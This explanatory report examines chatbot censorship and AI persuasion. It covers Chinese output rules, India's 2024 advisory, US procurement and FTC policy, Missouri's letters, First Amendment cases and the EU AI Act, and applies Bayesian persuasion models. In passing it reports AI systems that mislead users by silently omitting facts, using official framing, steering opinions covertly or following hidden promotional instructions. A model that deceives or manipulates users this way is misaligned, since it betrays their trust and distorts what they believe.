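Pan and Xu point out that politically informed users may ask a chatbot sensitive questions mainly to test it, and learn little from the answer. People who know less ask because they want to learn. They most need the facts the chatbot leaves out, and are the least likely to notice that those facts are missing.

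Official wording is easy to spot when it is clumsy, as in Kimi's answer about Australia, but much harder to spot when a fluent description of a photograph calls a camp a school. Simple software also struggles to detect it. In Yang and colleagues' data, a search for typical refusal phrases found 73% of refusals but fewer than 5% of the answers with official framing. The persuasion experiments showed that false statements are also hard to notice.

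Yang and colleagues argue that newer models are removing the signal users rely on to recognise censorship. This is plausible, but their study tested only models, so it did not measure whether users can still recognise censorship.

### Fear, friction and flooding

Most evidence on how censorship affects people comes from the ordinary internet. In testimony to the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Roberts divided Chinese censorship into three mechanisms:

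- **Fear** threatens people with punishment for what they say or read.
- **Friction** makes information more costly to find or spread, for example by blocking a website that people can still reach with extra software.
- **Flooding** distracts people from information or dilutes it with other material.

Censorship through fear works only if people know about the threat. In *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Roberts explained to Farrell that friction and flooding can redirect people without making the censorship obvious. For example, someone who gives up on a slow page may blame their internet connection.

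Fear, friction and flooding can all operate through a chatbot. The possibility that a company will suspend or report a user creates fear. A refusal adds friction, though more visibly than a slow page does. An answer full of official phrases resembles flooding. Omitting a fact also adds friction, since the user has to find it elsewhere, but the user doesn't know there is anything to look for.

Roberts (2020) argues in *Resilience to Online Censorship* that people resist censorship only if they are aware of it, have a reason to seek the information and have the means to get it. Sudden censorship can create the first two conditions. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2018) studied China's 2014 block of Instagram, which led many users to learn how to get around the firewall. They could then also reach sites that the government had blocked for years.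 A chatbot that suddenly refused to discuss a popular subject might have a similar effect, but one that quietly left out a fact probably wouldn't.

### An experiment with students in Beijing

*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) provides the best evidence on the effects of lifting censorship. Chen and Yang followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and gave a random subset free software to bypass the firewall. They also temporarily encouraged some of these students to read foreign news, partly by paying them for answering quiz questions about articles in the blocked Chinese edition of *The New York Times*.

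Free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information. But those who also received the encouragement kept reading blocked news after the payments stopped, so their earlier lack of interest was not permanent. Perhaps they had not known what the foreign sites offered.

SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors*, a Stanford University summary, reports that new exposure to the news made students 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64% more likely to consider studying abroad. The students also became more pessimistic about China's economy and government.

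Access combined with encouragement moved the median student from the 47th to the 56th percentile across all the outcomes, according to Lantern, an online collection of research on censorship. If the scores followed a bell curve, the shift would be roughly 0.2 standard deviations. One open conversation about basic income had a larger effect, but researchers measured it within minutes, whereas the students' changes persisted.

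The students passed on little of what they had learned. Chen and Yang conclude from this and the low initial demand that China's censorship could survive even if many citizens gained uncensored access. Students at Beijing universities are not typical of China's population, and people with less education or time might respond differently.

An uncensored chatbot might change few minds if people never asked it about politics, but it can also mention facts they didn't ask for. A student who asks about the history of Tiananmen Square could learn about the 1989 crackdown, and a rule against mentioning the crackdown would prevent that.

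### Propaganda as a show of strength

Official wording in an answer may affect people even if they don't believe it. In *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), the political scientist Haifeng Huang argued that crude propaganda mainly shows how strong the state is. A government that can make everyone repeat a dull slogan can probably also deal with protesters.

Huang surveyed Chinese university students and found that those who knew the official messages better were no more satisfied with the government, but were more likely to think it strong and less willing to take part in dissent. This was a correlation, so something else about these students may explain it. In Huang's later survey experiments, which are better evidence, heavy-handed propaganda made people less willing to protest and also lowered their opinion of the government.

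Other research suggests that even dull official material can persuade. Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2017) studied a new school politics curriculum that Chinese provinces introduced in different years. Students who used the new textbooks trusted officials more and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. Both findings could be right, since years of lessons and exams may persuade in a way that slogans can't.

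If Huang is right, a Chinese user who asks about Australia and gets a party slogan may mainly learn that the state controls even this conversation. An Estonian has much less reason to fear the Chinese state, so the same slogan would have little effect on them unless it persuaded them.

### Outputs measured, beliefs not

We found no experiment comparing the beliefs of people who used censored and uncensored chatbots. Researchers have measured AI persuasion by its effect on people's minds, but they have mostly measured AI censorship by what the models output. A refusal rate of 60% therefore does not show how many people hold a false belief as a result.

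Researchers could adapt the design of *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They could randomly assign users to either a chatbot that leaves out certain facts or an ordinary one, then test what both groups know and believe some weeks later. A third group, whose chatbot openly refuses to give those facts, would show whether people who notice a restriction look elsewhere.

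Such an experiment would need many participants, because few chatbot conversations concern politics. It would probably find larger effects on knowledge than on opinions, since a person can miss a fact without changing their opinion. It would be difficult to run in China, where the restrictions matter most, because offering the public an unrestricted chatbot there would break the rules under study.

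## AI output rules and official pressure outside China

Governments outside China rarely require tests of a chatbot's political answers before its public release. They are more likely to ban a technique, require a label, refuse to buy a product or send the company a threatening letter.

The Global Network Initiative sorts government interventions in AI into five categories: "hard" governance (binding laws and court orders), "soft" governance (voluntary standards), investment, procurement and informal influence. Hard governance is too broad a category for rules about outputs, because it includes both a licence that can keep a chatbot off the market and a labelling duty that doesn't change its answers. The table therefore splits hard governance into three categories and omits soft governance and investment, which seldom dictate what a chatbot may say.

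| How the measure binds | What a company risks by ignoring it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | It may not release the system | India's advisory of 1 March 2024, since replaced |
| Ban on a kind of output or technique | Fines, blocking or prosecution | The EU's ban on manipulative techniques |
| Disclosure duty | Fines, though it can keep its answers | The EU's rule that chatbots must identify themselves as AI |
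| Purchasing condition | Loss of the government's business | The US order on "woke AI" |
| Informal pressure | Whatever the official hints at | The Missouri attorney general's letters |

### India's two weeks of prior approval

In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, was a fascist. Gemini answered that some experts had described his policies that way. A junior minister said publicly that the answer broke Indian law. On 1 March, weeks before a general election, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory to online platforms. It required them to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indians any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested, and to make sure their models did not threaten the integrity of elections.

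Every language model makes mistakes, so "unreliable" could have covered all of them. The advisory also set no criteria for granting permission. Start-ups and investors objected, and the minister replied that the advisory applied only to large platforms. On 15 March, the ministry issued a replacement that dropped the permission requirement but kept the warning about elections. Companies now had to label such models as possibly unreliable.

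Lawyers doubted that the first advisory was legally binding. It could still have pressured platforms in India, because they risk losing their legal immunity for users' posts if the government decides they have been careless. India has since relied on disclosure instead, and the Global Network Initiative lists it among the countries that require watermarks on AI-generated content.

Britain got early access to models without any such rule. Under Rishi Sunak, the government agreed with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that its AI Safety Institute could test their most advanced models before release. The tests were about safety, and the institute had no power to block a release.

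### The US government as a buyer

President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not favouring "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

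The order's examples of bias include an image model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. Those pictures were inaccurate, and a government has good reason not to pay for them. But the order also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as part of DEI, and researchers study both as factual questions. A model that summarised the evidence on either might satisfy the first principle and fail the second. Because the neutrality rule names only one dogma, vendors can also guess which complaints the government will take most seriously.

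The order does not regulate the private market, and it lets a vendor satisfy the neutrality principle partly by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued in December by the White House budget director, set out how agencies should apply the order and restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI".

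Under his memo, every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model was built and tested, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. An agency may also ask for more, including:

- system prompts, especially on how the model handles disputed questions;
- the kinds of output that filters block;
- results of bias tests, such as matching questions about opposing political positions;
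- changes made to comply with any other government's rules.

If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

In October 2026, two large buyers applied the policy differently. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon told its purchasing officials that compliance was mandatory and gave them contract templates to adapt to each purchase. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, instead removed most of the contested language from its contract clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared,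 along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

But the GSA may still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and for any other factor the government chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. An earlier draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. The contractor's duty is now milder, but the government has more discretion, so a cautious company might restrict its model more than the clause requires. The clause took effect on 19 October, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

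The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argued soon after the July order that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. That depends partly on whether companies build a separate version of their models for the government, which would limit the purchasing rules' effects to officials and people who use government chatbots. If companies instead tune one model for all their customers, the rules affect everyone who uses it.

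American constitutional law gives the government more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator, but not unlimited freedom. In a 2013 case about grants to health charities, the Supreme Court held that the government can decide what it pays for, but cannot use the money to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. By the same reasoning, an agency could probably require a company to supply a neutral chatbot for the agency's website, but probably could not require it to change the chatbot it sells to the public.

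### State laws and "truthful outputs"

A second order, published in the Federal Register (2025) in December, concerns state AI laws. The president cannot cancel these laws by order, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. States with "onerous" laws could also lose some federal broadband money. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, also had 90 days to explain when federal law overrides such laws.

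The only example named in the order is a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which, according to the order, might force models to produce false results. Suppose a hiring tool gives women lower scores because the employer mostly promoted men in the past. If the developer corrects for this, the order's reasoning suggests that the tool has become less truthful, while a supporter of Colorado's law would say the developer had removed an error. A score that predicts how well someone will do a job is not true or false in the way a date is, so it is hard to say which output the law would alter.

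The FTC published its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* on 1 July 2026, more than three months late. The agency argues that a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers its model's output against their reasonable expectations, even if it does so to comply with a state law. The company might avoid deceiving them by being truthful about its model's aims. The FTC regards a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, meaning that federal law overrides it even though Congress never said so explicitly.

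By then, Colorado had changed its law. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes the original rules as already repealed, while the FTC calls the law "recently revised". The public comment period closed on 31 July, and the statement still appears to be a proposal.

Part of the FTC's argument is reasonable. A company that secretly instructs its chatbot to promote sponsored books, or basic income, is steering it against what users expect, and disclosure is a sensible remedy. But it is hard to decide what counts as steering, because developers shape every chatbot's answers in post-training and there is no untouched, truthful output to compare them with. To find that a company has suppressed accuracy, the FTC would need its own view of the accurate answer.

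This is the main objection from civil liberties groups. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) filed a joint comment on the FTC's proposal. Noble and Tsukayama write in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026) that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the plan to the FTC's 1978 attempt to limit television advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress reduced the agency's powers.

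### When official criticism becomes coercion

In July 2025, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, threatened to investigate OpenAI because ChatGPT had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He sent similar letters to Google, Meta and Microsoft. *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, by the free-speech group FIRE, reports that Bailey called the ranking "objectively" wrong, citing Trump's Jewish relatives and his decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem. Bailey treated the answer as a possible misrepresentation to consumers. He has since left office, and FIRE reports that no lawsuit followed.

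American officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it, but they may not threaten it in order to suppress speech. The Supreme Court made this distinction in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban anything, but it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers also called to ask what they had done in response. One distributor withdrew the books. The Court held that this was censorship, because people do not lightly ignore an official's veiled threats.

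*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to pressure on a third party. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's insurance and banking regulator, had privately offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously held that this, if proven, would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In such cases, lower courts usually consider the official's tone and power over the recipient, whether the official mentioned consequences, and whether the recipient took the message as a threat.

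At least two of these count against Bailey's letter, because he had the power to investigate companies under consumer-protection law and threatened to use it. The Global Network Initiative also mentions a letter of concern from members of Congress to xAI about antisemitic and violent posts by Grok. That letter is less coercive because individual members cannot open an investigation or impose a fine. Many readers will have more sympathy for its complaint, but it would have raised the same constitutional problem as the letter about Trump if Missouri's attorney general had sent it.

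Even a strong claim can be hard to win. After Vullo's case returned to the lower courts, an appeals court ruled in 2025 that she was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not show that officials had caused the removal of their posts. Bailey's own office had brought that case, arguing that federal pressure on companies violated the First Amendment.

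A chatbot user would have even more trouble than the *Murthy* plaintiffs, because someone whose post disappears at least knows which post it was. If OpenAI had quietly retrained ChatGPT after Bailey's letter, users would have seen the new ranking without knowing it had changed. The company could sue, but it may prefer to change one answer and keep on good terms with the official.

### Whether a chatbot's answer is speech

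All this assumes that the First Amendment covers what a chatbot writes. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed and wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling remains one trial judge's preliminary view.

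In the same month as Conway's ruling, a Georgia judge found for OpenAI in a case over ChatGPT falsely linking the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement. The judge applied ordinary defamation law, including the First Amendment's protections for speakers. Courts may therefore treat chatbot output much like speech in practice before any of them decides whether it legally is speech.

FIRE argues that engineers who build a model practise a craft, as writers and directors do. The Supreme Court gave this view some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where it treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in that case that First Amendment protection might weaken when a company leaves the choices to an AI. Nobody at OpenAI decided to rank Trump last or could have predicted the answer's exact wording.

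The argument for First Amendment protection is strongest for the instructions that people write. If a state ordered a company to add "present the tram favourably" to its system prompt, it would be dictating an editorial decision, whether or not the law protected the resulting output. FIRE warns that without First Amendment protection for AI, nothing would stop officials from mandating outputs. That is probably too pessimistic, because readers also have rights. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law restricting the delivery of communist propaganda from abroad because it violated the rights of Americans who wanted to receive it.

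### The European Union's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour, appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The company need not have intended to distort behaviour. A separate clause bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The bans have applied since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

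In the tram example, the chatbot that exploits a woman's fear of being alone in old age seems to use a manipulative technique, but it only changes her opinion of a tram line, which few people would call significant harm. The Act's ban would probably apply if the chatbot frightened her into emptying her savings account. Legislators had reason to set a high threshold, since a lower one might have outlawed much ordinary advertising and campaigning. As a result, the ban fits fraud and self-harm much better than politics.

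The Act also classifies AI systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, which means they need extra testing, documentation and human oversight. These requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. Disclosure rules with the same original date require companies to make clear that a chatbot is an AI, unless this is obvious, and to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect.

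Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that existing EU legislation may be insufficient to deal with AI that shapes opinion at scale. The wording of the Act gives their argument a lot of support. Consider a tool that polishes posts on a social network and makes each one slightly more favourable to gun control:

- The ban probably does not apply, because no single edit causes significant harm.
- The election rules do not apply, because nobody intended the tool to influence votes.
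- The writer knows that an AI is involved, and the readers are not talking to it, so the duty to identify a chatbot does not help them.
- The marking duty has an exception for tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the meaning.
- A separate duty to label AI-written text on matters of public interest has an exception for text that a person has reviewed and takes responsibility for.

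Each exception is reasonable on its own, since few people want a warning label on text with only minor corrections. But the Act applies to one system, one person or one text at a time, while the bias that Tsirtsis and colleagues describe becomes important only when it is repeated across millions of posts. The EU's Digital Services Act fits this problem better because it requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. Regulators could therefore ask a platform to measure the average bias of its writing tool.

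### Rules on method and rules on viewpoint

Rules on AI influence can restrict the methods a system uses or the views it may lead people to hold. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the rule treats both sides of a dispute the same. Suppose a city's transport policy includes a new tram. A rule against chatbots exploiting a lonely woman's fears protects her from both supporters and opponents of the tram. A rule against chatbots damaging the policy's reputation leaves supporters free to use any technique.

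Rules on accuracy are harder to classify. A ban on false statements looks like a rule on method because it applies to both sides, but someone has to decide what is false, and an official who dislikes a conclusion can attack it as an error. Bailey did this when he called a ranking of presidents "objectively" wrong. The risk is small for questions such as the date of an election, but large for ones such as which president did most against antisemitism.

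International human rights law offers a way to test both kinds of rule. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have ratified, protects freedom of expression (the covenant protects freedom of thought separately). Under its third paragraph, as the Global Network Initiative explains, a restriction must pass three tests:

1. **Legality.** A public law sets out the restriction precisely enough for people to know what they may do.
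2. **Legitimacy.** The restriction serves one of a few listed purposes: other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
3. **Necessity.** The government can show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and a specific threat, and uses the least intrusive means that would work.

The EU's ban on manipulative techniques does fairly well. Parliament and governments adopted it publicly, though a developer could reasonably wonder which techniques count as "purposefully manipulative". It protects other people's rights, and its demanding conditions, especially the requirement of significant harm, tie it to a specific threat. Whether a less intrusive rule, such as mandatory disclosure, would work depends on the kind of influence. Warnings protected people who argued with a chatbot, but not people who wrote with a slanted assistant.

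China's ban on chatbot output that harms the nation's image does much worse by the covenant's standards. The comparison is useful even though China has signed but not ratified the covenant and so is not fully bound by it. The ban is too vague for a company to know what it forbids. Protecting a country's image is not one of the purposes the covenant lists, and the UN committee that interprets the covenant has said that states should not prohibit criticism of institutions such as the army or the administration. The ban also does not require officials to identify a threat.

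The US purchasing order falls in between. Its phrase "ideological dogmas" is about as vague as "the nation's image", and because the order names DEI, its neutrality principle is partly a rule on viewpoint. If it applied to every chatbot in the country, it would probably fail all three tests. As a purchasing condition it restricts much less, because a company that loses the contract can still offer the same model to everyone else. The Global Network Initiative still notes concerns about how anyone could define bias objectively or prove that a model has none.

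### Regulating manipulation without judging truth

People cannot protect themselves from influence they do not notice, such as the hidden promotion in the e-book experiment. Competition between companies won't help much either, because a customer who doesn't notice a slant has no reason to switch. Governments already regulate hidden advertising and fraudulent sales methods for similar reasons, without deciding which products are best.

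Officials could use a rule against "manipulation" to suppress arguments they dislike, because the term is so flexible. A chatbot that mentions housebound pensioners when arguing for a tram may be exploiting a fear or giving a good reason for better public transport, and officials will probably decide which according to whether they want the tram. Enforcement can therefore turn a neutrally worded rule about methods of persuasion into a rule about viewpoints. Companies that fear a fine may also avoid the subject altogether, as Chinese companies appear to do when they refuse more than the rules require.

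Regulators could reduce this risk by examining what the company did rather than whether the chatbot's answer was right. A court can read a hidden instruction to promote one side, or a record showing that the company selected replies by how far they moved users' opinions. A rule against secret instructions would let a company campaign openly for the tram, and an official could enforce it without taking a position on the tram.

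Such a rule wouldn't cover a slant that came from the training text, because nobody gave an instruction. It also wouldn't help much where disclosure fails, as it did with the e-books. A broader rule would ban some effects as well as some kinds of secrecy, as the EU does, but then someone has to judge when influence has gone too far. It is safer for a court that publishes its reasons and allows appeals to make that judgment than for an attorney general to make it in a letter.

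### Requests that nobody discloses

Outsiders cannot apply any of these tests to pressure they don't know about. In 2026, the Oversight Board tried to find out how much of this pressure exists. *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (Asare-Kyei, 2026), written by a Board member, describes the Board's freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK. The Board chose countries whose governments often ask social media companies to remove content or hand over data, and whose information laws are reasonably accessible.

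It asked whether each agency had contacted AI companies to obtain users' prompts or the models' responses, to have a model produce or withhold specific information, or to have it promote or avoid particular opinions or factual claims. It also asked for the legal basis and examples. None of the 16 agencies supplied the information.

| Response | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Did not have the information or a relevant policy | 12, including all those in Brazil and Germany |
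| Answering would cost too much | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Would neither confirm nor deny holding most of it | London's Metropolitan Police |
| Exempt as commercially confidential | India's Election Commission |
| No formal response | South Africa's communications department |

The British department did not reply again after the Board narrowed its request, and India's Election Commission refused a second time on appeal.

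The twelve agencies may be telling the truth and have made no such requests, so the results don't prove secret pressure. But one of the twelve was India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which wrote the March 2024 advisory. Its answer makes sense only if it understood the questions to exclude general instructions like the advisory, or to cover a different period. A request for information also won't reveal a phone call that nobody wrote down.

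Companies disclose little more. Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many government requests for users' data they receive, how many they comply with and how many accounts are affected. OpenAI also publishes its policy on requests to remove or restrict content, under which it considers human rights and may inform users. Asare-Kyei found almost no information on what governments ask for.

FIRE supports a bill that would require federal officials to disclose their communications with companies about moderating content, including what chatbots produce. The bill would not have covered Bailey's letters, because he was a state official, so FIRE wants states to pass similar laws.

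## How steering beliefs differs from restricting outputs, and how the two combine

A government that wants people to support a tram line can have a chatbot argue for it or forbid all chatbots from mentioning its cost. The argument works only if it convinces people. The ban limits what chatbots can tell even those who would never have listened to the argument, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to want the tram.

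| | Steering beliefs | Restricting outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it acts on | Users | The company, and users through it |
| Means | Arguments, selected facts, slanted edits | Orders, approval tests, filters, penalties |
| Who can see it | Users, if the chatbot argues openly; often only the company, if it doesn't | Anyone, if the rule is public and the chatbot refuses; almost nobody, if it leaves facts out |
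| Whether people can turn elsewhere | Usually | Only to sources the rule doesn't reach |
| What happens to those who resist | Users keep their opinion | The company risks fines or closure; users may lose access |

A company that steers beliefs faces a trade-off between effect and visibility. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* concludes that a company needs open persuasion to have a large effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to drive users away. But users can leave only if they have an alternative. Restricting the alternatives can therefore make steering more effective, and a standard economic model helps show how much.

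### Winning support with selected information

The model comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). The paper's example is a prosecutor who chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, then must report the results honestly to a judge. The same numbers apply to a human or AI adviser who wants the public to support government policies.

Suppose 30 out of every 100 policies are good. Citizens can't tell which, and they support a policy only if they think it is at least 50% likely to be good. Without advice they support none of them, because each policy has only a 30% chance of being good. If an adviser honestly identifies the good policies, citizens support those 30.

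The adviser can do better by endorsing all 30 good policies and 30 of the 70 bad ones. Citizens know that half of the endorsed policies are good, which just meets their threshold, so they support all 60. The adviser can achieve this without lying by choosing a test that every good policy and some bad ones pass, such as counting a tram's passengers only in December.

Citizens in the model know exactly how the adviser works, and their beliefs are right on average. They think 60 policies are each 50% likely to be good and the other 40 are certain to be bad, which averages out at the starting probability of 30%. Because beliefs must be right on average, the most support any adviser can win is the starting probability divided by the threshold, or 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60%.

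The advice doesn't help the citizens choose correctly more often, though. They support 30 good policies and 30 bad ones and reject 40 bad ones, so they are right 70 times out of 100. They would also have been right 70 times if they had ignored the adviser and rejected everything.

### Adding a rival and taking it away

Now suppose a rival source tells everyone the truth about each policy. Citizens no longer need the adviser, and they go back to supporting only the 30 good policies. If the government blocks the rival, support returns to 60%.

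| What citizens hear | Policies they support |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| An adviser who endorses only good policies | 30% |
| An adviser who also endorses one in seven bad policies | 40% |
| An adviser who also endorses three in seven bad policies | 60% |
| Either slanted adviser, plus a truthful rival | 30% |
| An adviser who endorses everything | 0% |

Without the rival, the more skilful of the two slanted advisers wins 60% support and the other wins 40%. With the rival, both win 30%, so the extra skill makes no difference. Removing alternatives can therefore matter more than arguing well, because blocking the rival gains the skilful adviser 30 points, while its extra skill gains it at most 20.

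But blocking a source matters only if people would have used it. If one citizen in ten consults the rival, blocking it gains the government just three points of average support, from 57% to 60%. When Chen and Yang gave Beijing students free access to foreign news, few sought out political news until the researchers encouraged them.

Blocking rivals also doesn't help an adviser who endorses everything. Such endorsements carry no information, so citizens still think each policy is 30% likely to be good and support none. Even endorsing all the good policies and only half of the bad ones is too much, because then only 30 of the 65 endorsed policies, or 46%, are good. Support drops this suddenly only because every citizen has the same threshold, and it would fall gradually if thresholds varied. A chatbot that praises every government policy should therefore persuade poorly, even if it is the only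 chatbot in the country.

Citizens also have to believe that the adviser will keep to its method. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies official bodies whose reports a leader can sometimes replace. Suppose the government overrides the adviser one time in five, and orders an endorsement whenever it does. The rest of the time, the adviser can endorse only two in seven bad policies if it is to be believed. If the government overrides it more than three times in seven, nobody believes any endorsement. A chatbot's owner has a similar problem because it can change a system prompt within minutes, as xAI says an employee did with Grok.

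### Keeping an audience

A government also can't influence people who don't watch its news. Gehlbach and Sonin (2008), in *Government Control of the Media*, add the choice to watch to the model by giving citizens other uses for their time. Citizens watch state television only if the news improves their decisions enough to justify the time.

The next table applies their formula to the same 100 policies, assuming 300 people would watch an honest broadcaster. Citizens who don't watch support none of the policies.

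| Share of bad policies endorsed | Viewers | Share of all policies endorsed | Average number of supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 30% | 90 |
| One in seven | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| Two in seven | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Three in seven | 0 | 60% | 0 |

The strategy that was best with a captive audience is now the worst, because its advice is worthless and nobody spends time on it. In this example, the government does best by being honest. Gehlbach and Sonin find that some bias helps the government if a correct decision is worth more to people, since they will then put up with less reliable news. If supporting a good policy brings a citizen three times what they give up for it, rather than twice, the government does best when its broadcaster endorses about a fifth of bad policies.

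Consistent with this, *Media Freedom, Political Knowledge, and Participation* reports that citizens know less about politics and are more apathetic where governments own and control more of the media. The finding is a correlation, and apathetic citizens may also make it easier for a government to take over the press.

Advertising gives owners another reason to limit bias, because bias shrinks the audience and so reduces revenue. But Gehlbach and Sonin point out that a large advertising market also makes it more tempting for a government to seize private media, because it would then collect the advertising revenue and no longer have to pay the owners for favourable coverage. They argue that this helps explain why the Kremlin took over much of Russian television while the country's advertising market was booming. If chatbots follow the same pattern, commercial success will protect users from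 bias only as long as the government leaves the owners in charge.

Political bias probably drives fewer users away from a general-purpose chatbot than from a news channel. Most people use chatbots for homework, work or recipes, and a chatbot that slants its answers about the government is just as useful for those tasks. Gehlbach and Sonin's limit on bias is therefore likely to be weaker for these chatbots than for news channels.

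### People who don't know about the slant

*Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) tested the basic model with people in a laboratory. As the theory predicts, advisers chose partly informative tests, and the people they advised followed their suggestions. With two competing advisers, people received more information in total.

The theory assumes that people know how the adviser's test works, but chatbot users rarely have such knowledge. If citizens don't know that a government filters the adviser's answers, and they believe the adviser endorses only good policies, the adviser can endorse all 100 and win support for every one. The 60% limit no longer holds, because it depends on people taking the adviser's bias into account.

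If only some citizens are unaware of the filter, endorsing everything persuades those citizens but none of the others. It beats the subtler strategy only if more than 60% are unaware. A government that wants its chatbots to persuade therefore has a reason to hide the restrictions on them, and chatbots that leave facts out suit this purpose better than chatbots that refuse to answer. A government that mainly wants to frighten people would prefer that they notice the restrictions.

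In one respect, real people are easier to persuade than the model predicts. In the American voter and basic income experiments, people could tell that a chatbot was arguing for one side, but it still shifted their views. These chatbots gave reasons, while an adviser in the model gives only a verdict. A listener can learn from a good reason even if the speaker is biased.

Still, people don't seem to weigh the reasons carefully. In the contest between AI and expert humans, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the number of claims a persuader made explained 89% of the differences in persuasion between groups, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. The prediction that a completely one-sided adviser persuades nobody probably fits slogans and conclusions given without reasons much better than long conversations. A state chatbot that argued fluently for every policy might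 be quite persuasive, at least until people noticed that it always reached the same conclusion.

### Adding punishment

Governments can also punish people who oppose them. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Gitmez and Sonin, 2023) adds punishment to the same kind of model. Citizens choose whether to support or oppose a leader, and punishing opposition lowers the level of belief they need to choose support.

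In the policy example, suppose a penalty lowers the threshold from 50% to 40%. The adviser can now endorse 45 of the 70 bad policies instead of 30, and support rises from 60% to 75%. Each endorsement is less credible, but citizens need less convincing. Gitmez and Sonin conclude that governments which punish more will also use more intense propaganda.

If the penalty lowers the threshold to 30%, citizens support every policy even when they hear no advice. They still think each policy is only 30% likely to be good, so they are being coerced, and the propaganda is no longer needed. Someone who looked only at their behaviour could mistake this for successful persuasion.

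The theory challenges the idea that modern dictators use propaganda as a substitute for terror. Gitmez and Sonin point to Russia, where the government closed independent media and imprisoned many more opponents after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They show that removing the most sceptical citizens, through exile or prison, makes it worthwhile for the leader to direct more intense propaganda at those who remain. In their model, the leader gains nothing by sending each citizen a different message instead of one public message. The laboratory experiments on AI are partly consistent with this, since information about the participant added less than half a point to persuasion.

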